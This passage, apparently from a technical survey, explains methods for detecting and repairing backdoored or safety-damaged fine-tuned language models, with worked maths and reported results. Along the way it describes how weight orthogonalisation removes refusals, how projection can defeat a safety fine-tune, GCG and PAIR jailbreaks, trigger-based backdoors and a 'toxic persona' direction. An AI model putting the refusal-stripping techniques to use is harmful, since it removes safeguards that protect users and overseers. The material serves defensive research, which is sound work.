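Every layer and position gives a different candidate direction, and a candidate may separate the two sets of prompts without affecting refusal. Researchers therefore test each one on new prompts. Removing the right direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

To remove a direction, first scale r to length 1. The dot product a·r then measures how far an activation a extends along r, and direction ablation subtracts exactly that much:

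$$a'=a-(a\cdot r)\,r$$

Take a = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then a·r = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and

$$a'=(3,\,1)-2.6\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.44,\,-1.08)$$

The result is perpendicular to r, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Ablation leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along r, whereas steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount of a direction regardless of what the activation already contains.

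The same projection can be permanent. If a weight matrix W adds Wx to the residual stream for an input x, replace it with

$$W'=W-r\,r^{\top}W$$

Now W'x = Wx − (r·Wx)r, which is the ablated output. The fine-tuned matrix in the earlier toy case turned the input (1, 1) into (3, 3). After this edit,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1.28&-0.8\\-0.96&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

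and the input (1, 1) gives (0.48, −0.36), which again has no component along r. Researchers call this weight orthogonalisation. Applying it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream removes the direction from the whole model, at no extra cost when the model runs.

Arditi and colleagues used this edit to make models stop refusing, and some publishers of uncensored models do the same. The edit's effect shows that a small change along one direction can alter behaviour a great deal. A repairer would remove a direction in the same way to undo a backdoor, but would have to put something back to restore lost refusals.

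### Finding directions in the weight difference

Comparing averages requires examples of the behaviour, and someone who suspects a hidden backdoor usually has none. In WeightWatch, a method from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, the directions come from the weights instead. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream.
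2. Split each difference into simple parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

When an input points along vᵢ, the fine-tune adds output along uᵢ, and σᵢ sets how much. The operator keeps the 20 directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ from each matrix, then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. Any later input that goes outside this range is flagged, and the operator can reject it or project the direction out of the activations with the formula for a′.

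The toy adapter in the first section always added a multiple of (1, 2), so its only such direction is (1, 2) scaled to length 1. A real fine-tune has many, and the largest ones tend to reflect the most prominent things the model learned.

False alarms become rarer as ordinary inputs accumulate. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1-in-n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

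Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama-2-7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. These included LoRA adapters, full fine-tunes and models trained by reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. They report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In their detailed results, however, it flagged only 67% for one adapter with several alternative triggers.

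They blame the trigger words for that result, since "2024" and "OpenAI" also appear often in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar adapter with rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%. The quality of the backdoored model may matter too. The second adapter was somewhat incoherent, and so was an earlier set of full fine-tunes. For two of the three trigger types, WeightWatch flagged only 56% and 73% of those fine-tunes' completions.

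WeightWatch still did far better than the alternatives in the same tests. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Methods that look for patterns in activations do poorly because triggered inputs are rare. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main differences within a set of data, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10.

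These backdoor tests measured detection, but Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the projection itself on models after unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge. One model, Zephyr-RMU, scored 63.7% on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 31.2% after. Projecting out the flagged directions raised the score to 39.7%, or to 56.2% with a more sensitive setting that increased false alarms from 0.9% to 8.5%. General knowledge barely changed. So projection can reverse much of a fine-tune's effect without its training data.

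Projection can also reverse a fine-tune that made a model safer. On a version of Llama-3-8B with a safeguard against harmful output, projection combined with a compliant opening phrase raised the attack success rate to 82%, compared with 9.6% for the best of the other attacks. WeightWatch detects changes from the fine-tune that ordinary traffic seldom uses, whether or not they are harmful. It might flag medical questions if a hospital calibrated it on general conversation.

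Projection also failed to fully undo some fine-tunes. One model had learned false facts in place of its knowledge of Harry Potter. After projection, it named the series correctly but gave the wrong author.

### Removing a backdoor while keeping refusals

If someone has already found the trigger, a permanent repair is possible. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* presents one, called NEEDLE, that edits the weights by orthogonalisation. The simplest version would ablate the difference between average activations with and without the trigger. The paper tests this on a version of Gemma-3-4B with a backdoor that made it insult the user. Attack success fell to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse.

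NEEDLE therefore protects refusal while it removes the backdoor. For each layer, the repairer computes a backdoor direction b of length 1, after taking out any part that points along the average ordinary activation. The repairer then collects refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts, and extracts four perpendicular refusal directions from their activations. These form the columns of a matrix R. The edit is

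$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The vector u is what remains of b after removing its overlap with the refusal directions. Because u is perpendicular to them, subtracting multiples of it can't change the refusal part of the output. And because b·u = ‖u‖², the division makes the backdoor part exactly zero.

The earlier example shows the difference from plain ablation. Let the backdoor direction be b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that refusal lies along (1, 0). Then u = (0, 0.8), ‖u‖² = 0.64, and the activation (3, 1) becomes

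$$(3,\,1)-\frac{2.6}{0.64}\,(0,\,0.8)=(3,\,-2.25)$$

The edited activation has no component along b, and its refusal part is still 3. Plain ablation gave (1.44, −1.08), which cut the refusal part by more than half. Preserving the refusal part took a larger edit, which moved the activation by 3.25 instead of 2.6. The closer b lies to the refusal directions, the larger the edit has to be.

NEEDLE applies this to layers 12 to 34 in order. Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the repairer recomputes the activations each time and adds a small correction for any drift in the refusal directions.

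The researchers planted six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and six in the similar-sized Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, with two kinds of trigger for each behaviour. They compared NEEDLE with four defences that retrain the model:

- Clean fine-tuning uses ordinary instructions and answers.
- OSFT uses the same data but inserts the trigger into every prompt, so that the model learns to ignore it.
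- CROW penalises abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next.
- BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately backdoored copies to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes.

The table gives averages over the six backdoors, first for Gemma and then for Qwen. Negative numbers mean that capability improved or harmful answers became rarer.

| Repair | Attack success | Capability lost | Rise in harmful answers (points) |
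|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% | 4.0 / −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% | 1.4 / −2.4 |
| OSFT | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% | 6.0 / 3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% | 19.8 / 3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% | 6.5 / 1.4 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average attack success on both models. Its advantage over OSFT comes almost entirely from the four code backdoors, which NEEDLE eliminated and OSFT left working 84% to 92% of the time. OSFT removed the backdoor more completely in seven of the twelve cases, and it brought the insults and false refusals down to 1% or less.

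Backdoors that cause false refusals were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. Up to 6.5% of attacks still succeeded on Gemma and up to 15.5% on Qwen. These backdoors make the model refuse, so their directions lie close to the ones that NEEDLE protects. OSFT did better on these backdoors but usually left the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

OSFT is the fairest comparison for NEEDLE, because it also requires the trigger. Clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX don't, so some of NEEDLE's advantage over them comes from knowing the trigger. But OSFT's failure on code shows that this knowledge isn't enough.

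### Putting refusals back

Restoring lost refusals is harder in principle. Blocking one step in a process can stop a refusal, but restoring that step works only if the later steps still function. SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, relies on a refusal direction r₁ taken from the safety-trained base model. It adds this direction to the fine-tune's weights as follows:

1. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tune and collect the outputs of a weight matrix W.
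2. Find the few directions that account for most of those outputs, as the columns of a matrix U, and keep only that part of the matrix: W̃ = UUᵀW.
3. Strengthen the refusal direction within it, with a number α that sets the amount:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,r_1r_1^{\top}\tilde W$$

This is close to direction ablation with the sign reversed. An output h = Wx becomes

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r_1\cdot UU^{\top}h)\,r_1$$

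The edit amplifies any refusal signal already in the output along the directions that harmful prompts activate most. Harmless prompts should mostly activate other directions, so the edit should have little effect on them.

Chhabra and colleagues first tested which direction to add, using a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat and a simpler version of the edit that acts on the full matrix (W̃ = W). They attacked the model with GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for text to append to a harmful request until the model complies. GCG succeeded 31% of the time before the repair. Adding the base model's refusal direction cut this to 4%, while adding the fine-tune's own cut it only to 25%.

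Their measurements suggest why. The chosen layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction in the fine-tune than in the base model. Almost all of the drop came from earlier layers sending it a weaker signal, not from changes to its own weights. SPECTRA makes up for the shortfall downstream without undoing the changes that caused it. The base model's direction worked better because it separated harmful from harmless prompts more sharply at the last token before the answer.

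With the full low-rank method, the results varied by model and subject. The table shows the attack success rate before and after repair. "Plain requests" are harmful instructions from AdvBench with no jailbreak, and the last column uses harmful requests from the fine-tune's field.

| Fine-tune | GCG | Plain requests | Requests in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 28.78% → 11.56% |
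| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 0% → 0% | 8.45% → 7.05% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.44% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 21% → 0% | 71.83% → 7.04% |

The Gemma repairs are impressive, especially for the finance model, which had lost much of its safety. The Llama results are weaker evidence. The three Llama models still refused every plain request before the repair, so the test mostly measured resistance to jailbreaks. On the Llama finance model, SPECTRA had no effect on two of the other attacks.

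A repair that adds refusal might make the model refuse everything. Chhabra and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 harmless instructions, and it raised the share refused by at most 1.3 percentage points. Activation addition, which adds a fixed amount of the refusal direction while the model runs, raised it by 89 to 98 points. A milder setting would presumably have caused fewer refusals, but the gap supports making the correction depend on the input.

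SPECTRA needs no retraining, but α and the number of directions in U had to differ from model to model. Someone applying it to a new fine-tune would need test prompts to choose both values.

### Steering away from a misaligned persona

Emergent misalignment seems especially well suited to activation editing, because training on a narrow set of examples changes the model's behaviour on almost everything. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features to choose from, each with a fixed direction.

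They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to expose misalignment. They then tested the 1,000 features that had risen most by adding each one's direction to the original GPT-4o. This left ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

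Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned fine-tunes made such answers rarer. In both cases the researchers limited the strength of the edit so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction affects misalignment and doesn't merely accompany it. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

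Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pre-training, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character is an easy way to fit training data full of bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. If so, someone repairing the model can weaken the character without knowing which bad advice the publisher used.

One direction doesn't cover the whole problem, though. Models trained on insecure code, obviously bad advice and subtly bad advice misbehaved in different ways and had different features active. Steering towards the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, so steering away from it may leave a model that still gives wrong medical advice. The researchers also had favourable conditions. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was easy to elicit, and the fine-tuning was brief. (Retraining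 on a few hundred benign examples also suppressed the misalignment.)

A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train, and many open-weight models don't have a suitable one. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid the need for it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the procedure. The repairer describes a trait in words, such as "evil" or excessive flattery. A language model then writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers under both, and the persona vector v is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. To steer, the operator changes the activations h at every generated token:

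$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Lambert suggests that negative steering could correct unwanted changes from fine-tuning, but gives no figures for such a repair. The right strength is also uncertain, since some research indicates that increasing the strength eventually reduces the effect.

Constant steering changes every answer, including those that had nothing wrong with them. A method by Lu and colleagues, which Lambert also describes, acts only when necessary. They extracted vectors for more than 275 characters and found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that separates the model's normal assistant manner from the other roles. With v as this direction, scaled to length 1, and τ as a chosen minimum, the rule is

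$$h'=h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

If h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, then h·v is 2.6, which is 0.4 below the minimum. The rule adds 0.4v and gives (3.24, 1.32), whose component along v is exactly 3. It doesn't change activations that already reach the minimum. Lu and colleagues found that this rule reduced harmful answers in long conversations where a model had drifted out of its usual role. A deliberately harmful fine-tune is a harder case, because the change is in the weights and affects the model from the first token.

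### Where the damage to refusals sits

The main evidence against these repairs concerns models that have completely stopped refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models on between 5 and 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from more than 90% to zero.

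The damaged models still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations and applied it to the damaged version. In most cases the classifier still did well at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. But pre-trained models that had never learned to refuse separated the prompts almost as well, so recognising a harmful request evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse it. This makes the result less encouraging for repair.

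To find where refusal broke down, they ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream with the original's at every token, then let the damaged model's later layers continue. Replacing the stream at an early layer had almost no effect, but beyond a certain depth, around layer 15 of 32 for Llama, refusals returned abruptly. The damaged model's later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the original's activations.

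The damage has no fixed location. When Lee and colleagues froze Llama's first 18 layers and repeated the harmful training, refusals still fell to between 0% and 1%, and the depth at which they could be restored moved to layer 27 or 28. Freezing helped only when the harmful data was scarce. It kept refusals above 90% with five harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed by 25 examples.

They then tried the repair that takes less compute, adding the original model's refusal direction back to the damaged model's activations. They varied the layers, the strength and the way of adding it. The best setting on Llama restored refusals of harmful requests to 37%, compared with 92% for the original model. On Qwen2.5-14B one setting reached 98%, close to the original 99%, so a test on harmful requests alone would have made the repair look complete. But the model then also refused 66% of plainly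 harmless requests, while the original had refused none.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether any single direction could have done better. They took the difference between the original and damaged activations and added back only its largest component, which is one direction. At layer 22 of one damaged Llama, the full replacement restored refusals to 93%. The largest component alone restored none, and everything except that component restored 10%, so the repair needed both parts together. On Yi-1.5-9B, one direction brought refusals to 17%, compared with 85% for the full replacement.

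OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, behaved as the advocates would predict. One direction restored refusals to 82% at one layer and 100% at another, compared with 93% and 100% for the full replacement. These results come from only four damaged models, but they show that what works on one model may fail on another.

SPECTRA may have done better because the models it repaired were less damaged. The Llama-2 models that Chhabra and colleagues used still refused plain requests, so they had a refusal signal left to amplify. Amplification can do little when harmful training has removed nearly all of that signal. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues used newer Llama models and did not test SPECTRA itself.

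Directions taken from the weights did better in these tests than the refusal direction. Removing the two largest singular directions from each weight difference, the kind that WeightWatch monitors, restored refusals to between 76% and 100% on four models. Removing two random directions never brought them above 26%. However, the fine-tuning behind these results was short and changed only the attention matrices. On Llama, adapting more matrices reduced the repaired refusal rate from 99% to 74% of the original model's, and training for eight passes through the data instead of three reduced it to 35%. Neither change was meant to defeat the repair, and a publisher who tries to defeat it can eliminate its effect.

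## The case for repairs fitted to each model

RESTA adds the same safety vector to every fine-tune of a base model. Critics think the harmful part H differs too much between fine-tunes for any fixed vector to match it. Arazzi and colleagues trained adapters in pairs, with and without safety examples, and found that the changes that make a medical adapter and a legal adapter safe point in almost unrelated directions. If the critics are right, the correction has to be worked out separately for each model.

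Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, also object to changing every weight. Some weights matter a great deal to the fine-tune's task and very little to safety, so changing those too makes the model worse at that task for no benefit.

### Choosing which weights to change

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested four defences that act before or during fine-tuning. All four tended to weaken when the fine-tuning took large steps or made many passes through the data, which gave the team a practical reason to repair the finished model instead. Someone who starts from the finished weights doesn't need to know what step size or number of passes the publisher used.

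Antidote runs harmful questions and answers through the fine-tune and gives each weight a score, which is the weight's size times the size of the input it receives, averaged over the examples:

$$h_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here D is the set of harmful examples and X_j is the input to weight w_j on example X. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights (20% by default) to zero. A high score means that a weight matters for harmful text, but the same weight may matter just as much for ordinary text, and Antidote does not compare the two.

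Antidote's results were modest when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up between 0% and 50% of the data. It lowered the average share of harmful answers from 73.5% to 60.9% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the data contained no harmful examples, Antidote made no difference to safety. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later tested Antidote on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same task. The safety result was much better, with harmful answers falling from 11.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy fell from 92.4% to 84.9%.

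IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, edits only the weight difference. It uses the same kind of safety vector as RESTA, the base model's weights minus those of a copy trained to be harmful, to choose which changes to undo:

1. For each weight, compare the sign of the fine-tune's change with the sign of the safety vector. If they conflict, the change is a candidate for removal.
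2. Score how much each weight matters to the base model's refusals. The score is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, over a set of harmful questions.
3. Among the candidates, take the changes with the highest scores and return those weights to their base values.
4. Adjust the other weights to make up for the effect on the task. If the repairer undoes the change to weight i, the adjustment is

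$$\delta^{*}=-\frac{\theta_{ft,i}-\theta_{0,i}}{[M^{-1}]_{ii}}\,M^{-1}_{:,i}$$

M is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss (the model's training error) curves as the weights change. M⁻¹ with the subscript ":,i" is column i of its inverse.

Suppose a fine-tune changed three weights by (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) and the safety vector is (−0.5, −0.4, −0.1). The changes to weights 1 and 3 conflict with it. If only weight 1 matters much to refusals, IRR undoes the 0.6 and leaves the 0.2 alone, whereas RESTA would have shifted all three weights. If column 1 of M⁻¹ is (2, 1, 0), the adjustment is

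$$-\frac{0.6}{2}\,(2,\,1,\,0)=(-0.6,\,-0.3,\,0)$$

The −0.6 is the removal itself, and the −0.3 moves weight 2 to compensate. The changes that remain are (0, −0.6, 0.2).

Wu and colleagues tested IRR on three full fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat, all trained on harmless data. Each cell lists the share of safe answers to harmful questions, the same share under jailbreak attacks, and the score on the task the model was fine-tuned for.

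| Repair | Mathematics | Code | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% / 35.3% / 43.1% | 70.0% / 27.4% / 19.0% | 90.1% / 56.2% / 36.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 99.9% / 82.9% / 22.6% | 99.9% / 79.4% / 11.9% | – |
| RESTA | 99.3% / 77.0% / 41.9% | 98.8% / 78.6% / 14.9% | 98.8% / 88.9% / 33.0% |
| IRR | 99.6% / 79.7% / 42.9% | 99.0% / 81.1% / 19.0% | 98.8% / 85.3% / 37.1% |

(The published Safe LoRA figures for Chinese are identical to those for mathematics, which looks like a copying error.)

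IRR makes the models about as safe as RESTA does and keeps almost all of their skill, losing about one point in mathematics and four in code and Chinese. Safe LoRA's low task scores may be partly due to the set-up, because Wu and colleagues built its filter from their harmful copy, whereas Hsu and colleagues had built theirs from the developer's own safety training.

IRR's advantage seems to come mostly from its choice of weights. When Wu and colleagues removed changes at random, or ignored the signs, the task score fell much further for the same gain in safety. Leaving out the compensation step made little difference. But IRR still depends on a fixed safety vector, so it addresses the complaint about needless damage better than the one about harm pointing in different directions. It did outperform RESTA when both used a second vector trained on different harmful examples, and when the model's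 mathematics data included 1,000 harmful examples.

### Moving where the task is least sensitive

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, do without a safety vector. They take a set of harmful examples and a set of examples from the fine-tune's task, and look for a change to the weights that makes the model worse at predicting the harmful text while raising its loss on the task by no more than 0.1. The update is

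$$\Delta\theta=M^{-1}\,\nabla L_{harm}$$

where ∇L_harm is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples and M is now the Hessian for the task. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1), and the task loss curves ten times as steeply along weight 1 as along weight 2:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta\theta=M^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This update mostly changes weight 2, where changes damage the task less, whereas plain gradient ascent would move both weights equally. M is far too large to compute for a real model, so Bach and colleagues change only the adapter's weights and approximate M⁻¹.

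Curvature-aware restoration was tested on LoRA adapters trained on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. This training had raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses on AdvBench from 1.4% to 25.5%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 11.0%, and curvature-aware restoration lowered it to 3.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, curvature-aware restoration lowered the rate from 24.7% to 1.5%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both methods lowered the rate to zero, so the evidence that curvature-aware restoration outperforms Safe LoRA comes from a single model.

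The repaired Llama-3.1 model was still easy to jailbreak. When testers added four tokens chosen to bypass its refusals, it gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

Bach and colleagues think the method works because fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. They show that the harmful texts that are hardest for the original model to predict are also the hardest for the fine-tuned model. The correlation is at least 0.77 in six models, and much lower on ordinary text. This is indirect evidence at best. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.994, yet its fine-tuned version gave harmful responses to about a quarter of the test prompts, so the correlation can stay high even when a model no longer refuses reliably. Bach and colleagues also tested only adapters that had lost their safety by accident.

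### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

Antidote, IRR and curvature-aware restoration all need harmful examples, which someone who downloads an adapter may not have. Arazzi and colleagues propose NeWTral (neural weight translation), which requires only the builder of the repair tool to have them. A publisher trains a translator once for a given base model, and users then run their adapters through it without any data or retraining.

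To train the translator, Arazzi and colleagues made about ten pairs of adapters in each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. Each pair comes from a different dataset and consists of an unsafe adapter W_u and its safe counterpart W_s. They held back two pairs per field for testing. The translator T learns to produce the safe adapter from the unsafe one:

$$T(W_u)\approx W_s$$

A transformer repeats the same matrix shapes in every layer, so the method trains a separate network for each shape and uses every layer of every adapter as an example. Treating each adapter as a single example would leave only eighty pairs, which is very little data. The networks translate the matrices A and B separately. They are non-linear, and the correction they make depends on the adapter.

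For each shape there are in fact two networks. The cautious one learns a path from unsafe to safe. During training it receives points on the straight line between the two adapters,

$$x(t)=(1-t)\,W_u+t\,W_s,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

and learns to predict the direction and speed of travel, W_s − W_u. At repair time there is no safe adapter to aim for, so it starts at the unsafe one and follows its own predictions in many small steps. This technique, called flow matching, tends to preserve the adapter's skill but leaves more of the harm.

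The aggressive network predicts the safe weights in one step. It tends to make all adapters very similar, which erases much of what they had learned.

A small router then mixes the two. If S is the cautious network's output for a matrix and G the aggressive network's, the repaired matrix is

$$W_c=(1-g)\,S+g\,G$$

The router sets g, between 0 and 1, from six simple facts about the unsafe matrix, such as its average weight, its largest weight and its layer. Arazzi and colleagues train it to keep W_c close to both S and the true safe matrix, by minimising the sum of the two squared distances. The best value is

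$$g^{*}=\frac{\langle W_s-S,\;G-S\rangle}{2\,\lVert G-S\rVert^2}$$

For example, let S = (1, 0), G = (1, 2) and W_s = (1.5, 1). Then G − S = (0, 2) and W_s − S = (0.5, 1), so g* = 2/8 = 0.25 and W_c = (1, 0.5). The point between S and G closest to the safe matrix is (1, 1). W_c is only half as far from S because the router must also stay near S. W_s isn't available at repair time, so the router must estimate g. It did this fairly well on Qwen2.5-7B, where its choices had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the correction each matrix needed.

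Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral on seven pre-trained models that had never learned to refuse. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over two classifiers and a search for refusal phrases.

| Base model | No repair | Cautious network | Aggressive network | NeWTral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4% | 35.8% | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 32.5% | 9.9% | 16.6% |
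| Gemma-2-9B | 68.3% | 14.2% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.9% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.3% | 45.0% | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6% | 43.7% | 6.3% | 22.9% |

Across the seven models, NeWTral lowers attack success from about 70% to 13%. The aggressive network does equally well on average, so the router's main contribution is to preserve more of the models' skill. NeWTral is less effective on the two largest models, where more than a fifth of attacks still succeed.

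The translator also works on fields it wasn't trained on. When Arazzi and colleagues left a field out of training, attack success on that field's adapters rose by only 0.7 to 6.7 points, according to one of the classifiers. The translator is less effective against PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. By the same classifier, PAIR succeeded 71.8% of the time before the repair and 27.9% after it.

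Arazzi and colleagues also compared NeWTral with Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA, three repairs that rely on an aligned reference. SPLoRA prunes the adapter's layers that differ most from the reference, and CSULoRA shrinks the adapter towards the nearest safe update.

| Repair | Type of base model | Before repair | After repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Pre-trained | 71.4% | 53.7% | 24.8% |
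| SPLoRA | Chat | 54.1% | 46.8% | 13.6% |
| CSULoRA | Chat | 54.1% | 43.6% | 19.4% |
| NeWTral | Pre-trained | 71.4% | 10.5% | 85.4% |

The starting models differ, so the attack success rates after repair are not directly comparable. The last column corrects for the different starting rates but not for the different kinds of model. Safe LoRA's result is weak evidence about the method, because discarding parts of an adapter cannot create refusals that the base model never had. SPLoRA and CSULoRA were tested more fairly, on chat models with refusals to recover, and still removed less than a fifth of the harm.

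NeWTral worked much less well on adapters from outside the laboratory. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from Hugging Face and tested them with 1,000 misuse prompts. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a reduction of 29%, compared with about 80% in the main tests. Twelve adapters improved, and the other two got worse by 4 and 6 points. An adapter that gave risky financial advice improved the most, dropping from 63% harmful answers to 16%. Across individual answers, 207 went from harmful to safe and 61 went from safe to harmful.

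Some of this gap has a technical cause. The translator is designed for adapters of rank 32, and it left many of the matrices untranslated in the two adapters that got worse. The repair did nothing for one rank-64 adapter, but it cut harmful answers by 20 points after the adapter was converted to rank 32. Another five adapters were made to stop chat models from refusing requests, but the test attached them to pre-trained models, so it doesn't show how well NeWTral would work on the chat models where people use them.

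The hub result is still the better guide to what a user could expect today. The publishers in these tests also didn't take NeWTral into account, and a publisher who trains an adapter against the translator can defeat it.

### Retraining with very little data

Ordinary retraining also fits the repair to the model, because every training step depends on the model's current weights. Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o, suppressed emergent misalignment by retraining on a few hundred benign examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single safe example is enough to restore lost refusals.

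They chose it from 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. For each candidate selection w, let π_w be the model after retraining on it, π₀ the original safe model and π_ft the fine-tune. They looked for the selection that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{harm}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_w)+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{task}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ft}\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

KL measures how much two models' predicted answers differ, so the repaired model should respond like the original on harmful prompts and like the fine-tune on its task. The full formula has another term that keeps the search stable. The winning example paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. Every damaged model was then trained on it for ten passes.

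The table shows attack success before and after this retraining.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Database queries plus 100 harmful examples | 96.7% → 0.0% | 98.2% → 17.0% | 99.4% → 10.3% |

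Every repaired model was a little safer than the original, and scores on the database task fell by at most 0.2 points. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the retraining cut attack success from 15.4% to zero, while Antidote reduced it only to 10.8%. The retraining took about a minute of GPU time.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain this by showing that the training signal for safety lies in a few directions, almost opposite to the signal from harmful training. This gives some support to advocates of subtraction, because a fixed correction might work better than Arazzi and colleagues expect if harmful training keeps pushing models along the same few directions.

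The repair was less complete when Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tried it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 20% harmful data, and one-example retraining lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 11.5% to 4.1%. It raised the rate from 1.6% to 3.4% on a fine-tune with no harmful data. They used different prompts and a different judge, which may explain some of the disagreement.

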